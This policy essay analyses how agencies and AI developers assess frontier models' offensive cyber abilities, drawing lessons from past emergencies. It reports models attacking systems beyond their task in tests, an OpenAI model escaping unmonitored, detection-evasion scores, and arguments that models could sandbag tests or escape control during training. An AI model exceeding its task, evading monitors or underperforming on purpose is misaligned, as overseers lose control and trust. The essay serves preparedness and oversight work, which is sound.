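Biosafety rules haven't prevented every accident. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after working in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 2004, the SARS virus infected staff at an institute in Beijing, and the resulting outbreak killed one person. But a virus can't plan an escape or persuade someone to let it out. AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and that they limit in advance what it could do.

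The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew a similar lesson in August, saying that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

OpenAI had to judge Astra, its most capable model, while AISI's riskiest tests were on hold. On 7 August, when it still had only preliminary results, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold.

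The evidence OpenAI gathered in between shows why its first answer was so vague. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. When specialists had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and produced working attacks.

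Later evidence was consistent with the early results and justified OpenAI's caution in August. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical, arguing that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other filters to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

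OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one most likely to stay within the limits people set for it. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Less than a month later, on 28 September, AISI, an outside tester, reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tests were different, but OpenAI's result covered only one set of situations.

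A third assessment reached a more reassuring conclusion than later results would support. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". However, OpenAI described the browser and operating system that Astra had broken into as hardened. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", which has no agreed definition. Irregular limited its statement to what it had observed, but anyone who repeated it without that qualification would have presented Astra's failure in these tests as a limit on what it could do.

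### Who gets to test

Meanwhile, AISI's access to new models was becoming less certain. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic gave nobody outside the US access to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's sources and quotes a senior US official as calling it standing policy.

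By October, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan. He acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology can't count on such arrangements being permanent, The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Narayan also promised better preparation for serious AI incidents, including possible rules for reporting incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the government had only promised to consider such measures. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she points out that the government set no timetable and placed no new duty on AI developers, and that a reporting rule might require reports only from the victims of an incident.

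### Zero Energy

By then AISI had a much harder test, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate systems, management and research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI told the models to take control of the research area and gave them no hints.

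On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

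GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 50-million-token limit from its earlier hacking exercises, at least half of those 12 successes would have counted as failures.

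If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy was at least 78%, with 95% confidence. How far this carries over to a real company depends on the conditions of the test, which bias the result in different directions:

| Condition of the test | Probable effect on how dangerous the models look |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Too high for an ordinary customer, but not for someone who stole the weights |
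| Automatic defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding | Too high |
| A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords | Too high for an attack from outside |
| One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the systems lacked patches from September onwards | Too high for a fully updated network |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment | Unclear, because it was simpler to explore but had fewer weak spots |
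| The models had no internet access | Too low |
| The models had no human help, and better scaffolds or larger budgets were possible | Too low |

The configuration error matters most for interpreting the figures. AISI had meant to test whether a model could break in from outside and then take over the network, but because of the error it mostly tested what a model could do once it had a foothold. AISI describes its results as minimums, which is fair for attacks that start from a foothold but not for attacks from outside, because the models might have failed at the stage they were able to skip. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

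The results also don't show that the models could avoid being caught. Irregular had separately measured how well the models evaded detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this evidence, the improvement that took OpenAI's models from no successes to 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy did little to help them evade detection. A bank with an alert security team may have been safer than the headline suggested, though nobody had tested that directly.

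Irregular's other figures show how short tests can mislead. On its individual network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, so an official who saw only those scores would have thought the models nearly equal.

### What the NCSC told people to do

The NCSC published its advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, or could get past a capable security team.

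He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, repair flaws in the rest within hours instead of days, and watch continuously for intruders. They should replace or take offline any old systems they can't repair or monitor, and assume in the meantime that attackers may already be inside. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

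This advice is sound whether Zero Energy overstated or understated the danger, because faster repairs also protect a company from human attackers. It is less useful for setting priorities. Repairing flaws within hours costs money and can interrupt a service, and Haigh could not tell a particular company whether a model could break into its network.

Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months behind closed models. AISI had found in July that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than in most of 2025. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, Haigh's estimate could mean as early as January to March. It depends on the trend continuing, but it gives organisations a deadline, after which OpenAI's safeguards would no longer protect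 them much.

Evidence from real attacks was less alarming. The NCSC's annual review, published in November, drew on 337 incidents and found that attackers had not used AI to carry out any new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. This is consistent with the December warning, because the review covers what attackers had done with the AI available to them, mostly before the Astra models came out. It does suggest that criminals were still doing much less with AI than models could do in tests. There was a similar gap between possible and actual use of Log4Shell in the months after its discovery.

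### Which differences mattered in practice

The lack of an upper bound caused problems throughout the year. Statements that a model could do at least a certain thing, including AISI's in April and OpenAI's in September, held up in later testing, but statements about what models couldn't or wouldn't do held up less well. Astra compromised a well-defended network after Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. AISI's simulations produced the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's had not, and AISI wrongly expected Zero Energy to last through 2026.

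There is less evidence that abilities surfaced late in models whose weights stayed the same. Most of the year's gains came with new weights, as in the May checkpoint of Mythos Preview and in GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, because it had been available for almost three months before AISI published what it could do to Zero Energy. AISI probably hadn't tested for that ability earlier, though it could have found it with the same range. No published result comes from rerunning the April version of Mythos Preview with a better scaffold, so we can't tell from these assessments how much an old model gains over time. Late-surfacing abilities are a real danger in principle, but in 2026 new models arrived so quickly that the danger had little time to matter.

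Agencies could give only limited advice because they had no causal model. Experts examined Zero Energy's design and found no way through, but the models later found one. Nobody could tell from that result which real networks would fall, so Haigh could say only that some share of them would.

A shared severity scale would have made less difference to the British response, because the NCSC gave useful instructions without one. OpenAI's scale was vaguely worded but still worked inside the company, because even a suspicion that a model had reached the Critical level was enough to trigger stricter security. A published rule linking test results to actions might have spared officials in Washington some improvising in May, though it wouldn't have settled their dispute over who should be in charge.

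The fast assessments identified the right kind of threat. Within six days, AISI had picked out long, unaided attacks as the important change, and the next eight months confirmed this. AISI could work that fast because it had prepared. It already had The Last Ones when Mythos Preview appeared, and in November it could test GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, before the model's release, because it had spent five months building Zero Energy. Both Astra models reached 100% on that range, so it can now compare the attacking ability of new models only by how long they take and what they cost.

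## Which lessons transfer, which fail and which need changing

British organisations could follow the NCSC's advice to repair flaws within hours even if they did not know the limits of an AI model's abilities. Anyone telling well-defended companies that they could relax would have needed to know those limits.

The four-step test can sort other practices in the same way, by checking whether each one needs any of the four conditions that AI lacks: a limit on the threat, an object that stays the same, a causal model and a shared scale.

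| Practice | Precedent | Enabling condition it needs | Verdict for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the specimen at once | Scientists in southern Africa published Omicron's genomes within days | None of the four | Transfers, if developers agree access beforehand |
| Set independent teams to work in parallel | Several laboratories tested antibodies against Omicron in the same week | None of the four | Transfers, but the best genuine result counts, not the average |
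| Review the episode afterwards | The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Log4j | None of the four | Transfers |
| Protect people before the facts are in | CISA's Log4Shell directive and the US 50-mile advice at Fukushima | None for deciding to act, a causal model for calculating how far to go | Transfers for actions that people can afford if the alarm is false |
| Give a provisional label | WHO named Omicron a variant of concern before it knew the severity | A shared scale | Needs changing: add what the model did and a date for revision |
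| Give the all-clear | Software companies listed products that Log4Shell didn't affect | A limit and a stable object | Fails |
| Draw a safe zone from a computed limit | Emergency planning zones around reactors | A limit and a causal model | Fails |
| Rank threats by a single score | CVSS scores for software flaws | A shared scale and a stable object | Fails |
| Close the file | Japan's declaration of cold shutdown at Fukushima | A stable object, or a danger that only shrinks | Fails, so the assessment needs an expiry date |

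### Sharing a model before anyone understands it

Within days of South Africa and Botswana disclosing the Omicron variant, Britain, the United States and many European countries restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for its skill at detecting variants.

An AI company that reports an alarming result early runs a similar risk. It may lose customers and attract regulators' attention, while a rival that tested less carefully stays out of the news. The EU's code of practice for AI developers offers a little protection, because reporting a serious incident under the code isn't an admission of wrongdoing (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

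The developer and the assessors also need to agree before an emergency on how soon the assessors get access, whether they get a version without refusals, whether they may fine-tune it, who pays for the computation and what they may publish. Ordinary outside review may be careful, but it is much too slow to give an answer in the first week. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of the company's board receiving it and have 30 days to comment.

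Governments would need people to do the testing too. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps of outside experts who already have security clearances and train together, so that officials can call them up in a crisis. It also suggests keeping specialists on retainer.

Several teams are better than one, though an agency has to combine their results differently from the way a virologist does. In the second week of December 2021, laboratories in Durban, Stockholm and Frankfurt, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and BioNTech, all reported that antibodies worked less well against Omicron. Their estimates of the drop ranged from about 7-fold to about 40-fold, partly because they used different blood samples and methods, but scientists could pool the figures to get a better estimate.

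If one team tests an AI model with set-ups *T*₁ and another with *T*₂, their combined result is the better of the two:

*C*(*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂) = max { *C*(*T*₁), *C*(*T*₂) }

If one team gets the model to break into a network and two teams fail, someone should check the success, and the agency should then report that the model can do it, because averaging the three results would hide the finding.

The teams also have to work differently from one another. If each has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous set-up, three independent teams have only a 6.4% chance of all missing it. If all three use the same public scaffold, that chance may stay close to 40%.

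The overlap between teams' findings gives a rough idea of how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 10 ways for a model to attack a network, another finds 8, and 4 are the same. The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, and the teams have found 14 of them. If only one were the same, the estimate would be 80. These estimates are usually too low, because both teams tend to miss the ways that are hardest to find.

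Reviews after the event may work even better for AI than they did for the older emergencies. Nobody can rerun Fukushima, but investigators can put a model back in the same situation many times and change one detail at a time, if the developer has kept the weights, instructions and logs and shares them. Somebody also has to do the review, and the US government dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. CNAS has since called for a permanent process for reviewing AI incidents.

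### Acting before the facts are in

CISA issued an emergency directive on 17 December 2021, a week after Log4Shell became public. It gave federal civilian agencies six days to find systems that contained Log4j and took in data from the internet, and to update, temporarily fix or disconnect them. It also told agencies to assume that attackers had already got into affected systems and to look for signs of intrusion. CISA didn't yet know how many attackers would use the flaw. Fewer did than many experts had predicted, but this doesn't make the directive a mistake.

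On 16 March 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) of the Fukushima plant to leave, although Japan's own evacuation zone had a radius of 20 km. The Commission had little information from the plant and relied on calculations of the doses that hypothetical releases would cause. On the same day, its chairman wrongly told Congress that a pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had lost its water. In most directions, the advice proved more cautious than the accident required.

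The Commission could decide that people should leave based only on the belief that things could get much worse. To choose 50 miles, it needed a causal model that estimated the dose at each distance from an assumed release. An agency facing a dangerous AI model can decide to act, but it can't do an equivalent calculation. CISA's directive is therefore the better precedent to follow, because it covered exposed systems without anyone having to calculate how likely an attack on each one was.

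OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence about Astra. By 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, it had paused its deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the preliminary evidence on Astra and the July incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked into outside systems, as reasons for the company's new urgency about safeguards. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have acted on the Astra evidence without the incident.

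Later tests confirmed OpenAI's suspicion, but an outside agency in its place would have had to say what Astra had done in the tests. It would also have had to say when it would revise the judgement, because a provisional label with no revision date can easily become permanent.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making, in which planners test each option against hundreds of possible futures and look for actions that work in many of them. This suits an agency that has a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no forecast it can trust. For example, checking that backups work is useful against a strong model, a weak one or a human hacker.

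### What false alarms cost

Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *B* the loss that early action would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of acting. Early action is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *B* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *B*

One federal department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, or $3.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. If such work could prevent a $100 million breach when a threat is real, responding to every alarm would save money on average even if about 24 in 25 were false.

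Some precautions are easy to undo. In December 2021, Quebec took nearly 4,000 government websites offline to check them for Log4j, although it had no sign of an attack, and restored them as staff finished the checks. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of any. If that was a false alarm, it mainly delayed people's access to the model.

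Other precautions do irreversible harm. More than 50 patients from hospitals and care homes near Fukushima Daiichi died during or soon after a badly organised evacuation. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for making a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone, when they could have produced it and then waited to see whether the virus spread.

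An AI agency can also separate the decision to prepare from the decision to act. It can ask hospitals to prepare this week for disconnecting their networks, and ask them to disconnect only if a second test or a real attack provides more evidence of the danger.

Precautions at AI companies are also becoming expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If the computation for a run would otherwise cost $500 million, monitoring adds about $100 million, whether or not anything goes wrong.

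Repeated false alarms also damage an agency's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, as Mengesha points out, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. An agency could limit the loss of trust by keeping a public record of its alarms and explaining in advance what evidence would make it withdraw one.

### Promises an agency can no longer make

During the Log4Shell emergency, a software company could truthfully tell customers that a product didn't contain Log4j, and the product would stay free of the flaw until somebody changed it. A similar promise about an AI model holds only until somebody builds a better scaffold, so an agency can only offer reassurance about particular kinds of attacker as of a given date.

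A single score can't replace that kind of detail. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for a model, and suggests combining it with other tests.

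Perplexity expresses a language model's loss as a number of equally likely next tokens. Developers could use it to compare overall progress if they all measured it on the same text. It would rank dangers poorly, because loss doesn't reliably predict performance on a particular task, and a better scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence don't guarantee control.

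Closing an assessment is just as risky. In December 2011 the Japanese government declared that the Fukushima reactors had reached cold shutdown. By the Way–Wigner formula, Unit 1's fuel was then producing about 0.4 MW of heat, compared with 14 MW an hour after shutdown, and this heat could only keep falling. But if people keep an AI model's weights, what they can do with the model can only stay the same or grow, so the agency shouldn't close its assessment while anyone can still run the model.

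### A margin, an expiry date and reasons to test again

An agency can turn a test result into a planning assumption by adding a margin for what the testers missed and what people may invent later. Barnett and Thiergart point out that protection has to go beyond the abilities shown in tests, but that nobody can be certain how far. The margin is therefore a guess, but publishing it lets others challenge it and the agency check it later.

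For hacking, AISI's work on computing budgets gives a starting point, since a budget 20 times larger let the best models complete tasks about 7 times longer. If task length *H* grows as a power of the budget *B*, then:

*H*₂ / *H*₁ = (*B*₂ / *B*₁)ᵃ, where *a* = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

Suppose testers find that a model can complete four-hour tasks on a given budget, and expect attackers to spend ten times as much. The margin is 10⁰·⁶⁵, or about 4.5, so the agency should plan for 18-hour tasks. This estimate extends a line through only two points, and the real curve may flatten. It also leaves out fine-tuning and better scaffolds, which could make 18 hours too low.

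An agency could eventually base its margins on its own record. Each time a new test of the same model gave a higher result, the agency would note the increase. After 20 re-tests, it could choose a margin that would have been large enough in 18 of them.

Another way to get a margin is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that does this with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model approaching a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on its development or release.

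In an assessment, only the findings about what a model can't do need an expiry date. A model that has broken into a network once will still be able to break into that network next year, but the assumption that it can't manage tasks longer than 18 hours may no longer hold by then.

Nobody has good figures for how quickly people get more capability out of a model whose weights haven't changed. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers a series of new models, so it may overstate progress with a single model. As a cautious substitute, it suggests that doubling the margin would add less than five months. If the expiry date passes without a new test, people should keep the precautions in place but stop relying on the earlier reassurance.

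Some events should lead to a new test before that date:

- somebody publishes a scaffold that clearly improves the model's results
- attackers can afford a larger budget than the agency assumed, perhaps because prices have fallen
- the developer changes the weights or gives the model new tools
- somebody steals or publishes the weights, or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model
- a real incident reveals an ability that the tests didn't.

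The agency could keep a few tasks that the model has failed and try each popular new scaffold on them, since repeating the full test after every new scaffold would be too slow. If the model succeeded at one of these tasks, the agency would have a reason to repeat the full test.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) offers a similar way to choose tests that are easy to run. It starts with a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For biological weapons, this might mean having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Any ability the model would need for the limit eval can become the subject of an easier test. If the model passes the limit eval itself, Karnofsky thinks people should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly, because they have no practical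 way left to check. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which brought AISI close to that position for attacks on company networks.

### What companies and governments already require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring all three additions. Independent experts wrote it in working groups whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares the code's safety chapter with Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and California's SB 53.

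| Rules | Margin | Regular reassessment | Events that require reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Required, without a figure | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes, including new tools or more computation when the model runs |
| Anthropic | No figure | A risk report every three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal one that poses significantly greater risks |
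| OpenAI | Treats test results as lower bounds, without a figure | No fixed interval | A large rise in capability or a significant change in how people can use a model |
| SB 53 | None | Yearly review of the company's framework | A new or substantially modified model |

The code's margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Its weakness is that the code doesn't set a figure for it, so two companies could comply with very different margins. The code also calls for lighter tests at points that the developer chooses, based on factors such as training computation or user access. The think tank CSET adds that developers must go through the full risk process before a release or a significant update.

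Zhang and colleagues highlight another useful rule, which requires developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might exceed it. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

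Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was more specific than its 2026 version. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computation and every three months, with warning tests designed to leave a sixfold buffer. The 2026 version lets the company judge what counts as "significantly more capable", and doesn't list a better scaffold as a reason for a new report. None of its four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking.

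GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but under the new policy even a well-timed re-test might not stop a release.

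OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so its rules may soon change. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk levels for hacking, manipulation, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

A margin also needs a clear threshold to protect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies it examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their policies often left important decisions to the company by using phrases such as "may consider". The median overall score was 18%. The scores compare written promises with standards from industries like aviation, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

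Deadlines for reporting incidents are much more precise. Zhang and colleagues list 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act for safety incidents, and two days under the EU code for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But these deadlines begin with an incident. If a test reveals a dangerous new ability and nobody has been harmed, the company may have no duty to report it that week. US federal testing is voluntary, so officials can't use it to make a company return for a second test.

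### A statement for the first week

The following statement is an example of what an agency could write four days after a developer reported a worrying result. The developer, Larkfield, and its model, Heron 4, are invented.

| Part | Statement of 5 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| What testers have shown | Heron 4 took control of a simulated hospital network in 4 of 12 attempts, starting from one ordinary staff account. It had no human help. Two people read the record of each success and found no cheating. |
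| Set-up | Testers used the weights of 1 March with Larkfield's filters off. Heron 4 had a terminal and common security tools, but no internet access, and could use 60 million tokens per attempt. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it. |
| What testers have not tried | Fine-tuning, larger budgets, several copies working together, help from a human expert, attacks without a staff account, and networks with security staff on duty. Nobody should assume that Heron 4 would fail in these conditions. |
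| Who has access | Forty companies, with the filters on. Larkfield has not published the weights and has found no sign of theft. |
| Planning assumption | A criminal who gets past the filters can use one stolen password to take over a hospital network within a day, and will succeed in most attempts. |
| What hospitals should do now | Require a second login step for every staff account, separate medical equipment from office computers, and check that backups work. Do not cancel appointments or disconnect medical systems because of this statement. |
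| Next test | By 2 April 2027, with fine-tuning and 300 million tokens per attempt. The agency will test sooner if Larkfield changes the model, somebody obtains the weights, a better scaffold appears or a real attack shows greater ability. |
| Expiry | The planning assumption expires on 2 April. Hospitals should keep the precautions in place after that date until the agency replaces this statement. |

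Four successes in 12 attempts with this set-up are compatible with a true success rate of about 10% to 65%. The planning assumption goes a little further, to "most attempts", because testers haven't tried larger budgets or fine-tuning. The agency can defend this assumption without claiming to know the true rate.

The list of untried conditions is meant to stop readers from mistaking missing tests for failures. It could also give criminals ideas, so the agency might share some details only with hospitals and government. It should still publish the planning assumption, because people can't prepare for a danger that officials describe only as "significant".

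The advice to hospitals takes into account the harm a false alarm could do. Working backups are useful even if Heron 4 turns out to be much weaker than the agency assumed, but cancelling an operation can harm a patient. The statement gives no overall severity score, so a hospital manager can use it without learning a new scale.

### Flaws and proofs that an AI has produced

In 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, a successor to Naptime, had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. They could do this without knowing anything about the model because they had the code, could reproduce the error and could check that their repair worked.

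Mathematical proofs are even easier to check without trusting whoever wrote them. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that each step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove, but they can do this without trusting the model.

| Condition | Software flaw | Formal proof | The model that produced them |
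|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Affects only systems that run the faulty code | Establishes only the theorem it states | Nobody knows the most it can do |
| Stable object | Stays in that version of the code | Doesn't change | Can do more with a new scaffold, even if the weights stay the same |
| Causal model | Engineers can trace the faulty lines | Readers can follow each step | Nobody can calculate its abilities from its weights |
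| Shared scale | CVSS, despite its faults | A proof is valid or it isn't | No agreed scale |

The SQLite report showed only that Big Sleep could find at least one flaw of this kind. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 flaws found in later work.

Old methods can also fail when there are too many flaws to assess. A team that can assess 20 a week would need almost a year to get through 1,000. In 2024 the US National Vulnerability Database fell behind and left thousands of reported flaws without a full analysis. CVSS would still suit every flaw an AI found, but analysts might not reach the dangerous ones before attackers did.

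### How much should emergency plans depend on tests?

Several groups want governments to build AI emergency planning on the older fields. Wasil and colleagues call for formal plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security officials. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human control should trigger an emergency response, and they want developers to set up and practise procedures for raising the alarm.

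China has gone further in fitting AI into its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance published later that year sorts AI security incidents into four levels of severity and divides the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for dangerous abilities to the prevention and monitoring stages. They compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Mengesha thinks current policies already concentrate too much on prevention and would put more effort into preparing to respond when it fails.

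Barnett and Thiergart object to making tests the main safeguard. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of much more capable AI. They accept that tests can prove a danger and give governments common evidence to discuss. But a system acting on its own might use abilities that testers couldn't bring out, or perform badly in a test on purpose. It might also escape control during training or internal use, before the final tests. In their view, tests can show the latest point at which people must act, but waiting until then may be too late.

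This argument is a serious problem for a company that treats a model's failed attack in a test as permission to release the model with fewer protections. It doesn't weaken a plan that tells hospitals to improve their defences after a model has broken into a simulated hospital. Many company policies use the same threshold to decide both when stronger safeguards are needed and when the company can carry on without them.

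Karnofsky argues that companies should act on rough thresholds, making educated guesses and revising them, because they could wait years for thorough research while AI kept improving. The sceptics haven't offered a better test. Barnett and Thiergart believe that researchers lack even a theoretical way to establish that a system is safe in the sense they care about. If they are right, the alternative to imperfect thresholds may be to stop development. People who think a halt is impossible will probably prefer the thresholds, but those who think the first serious failure could be irreversible have good reason not to.

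Rough thresholds may also make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players didn't know where the threshold for disaster was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. AI companies may show less restraint if each can argue that the danger is still distant. Publishing a planning assumption would give them a common figure, though they could still dispute it.

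Faster testing also can't replace protections that run all the time, such as security for the weights and monitoring of models inside the company. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it had never monitored the model that escaped in July. Monitoring might have alerted its staff that the model was getting out, but a more accurate capability score wouldn't have.
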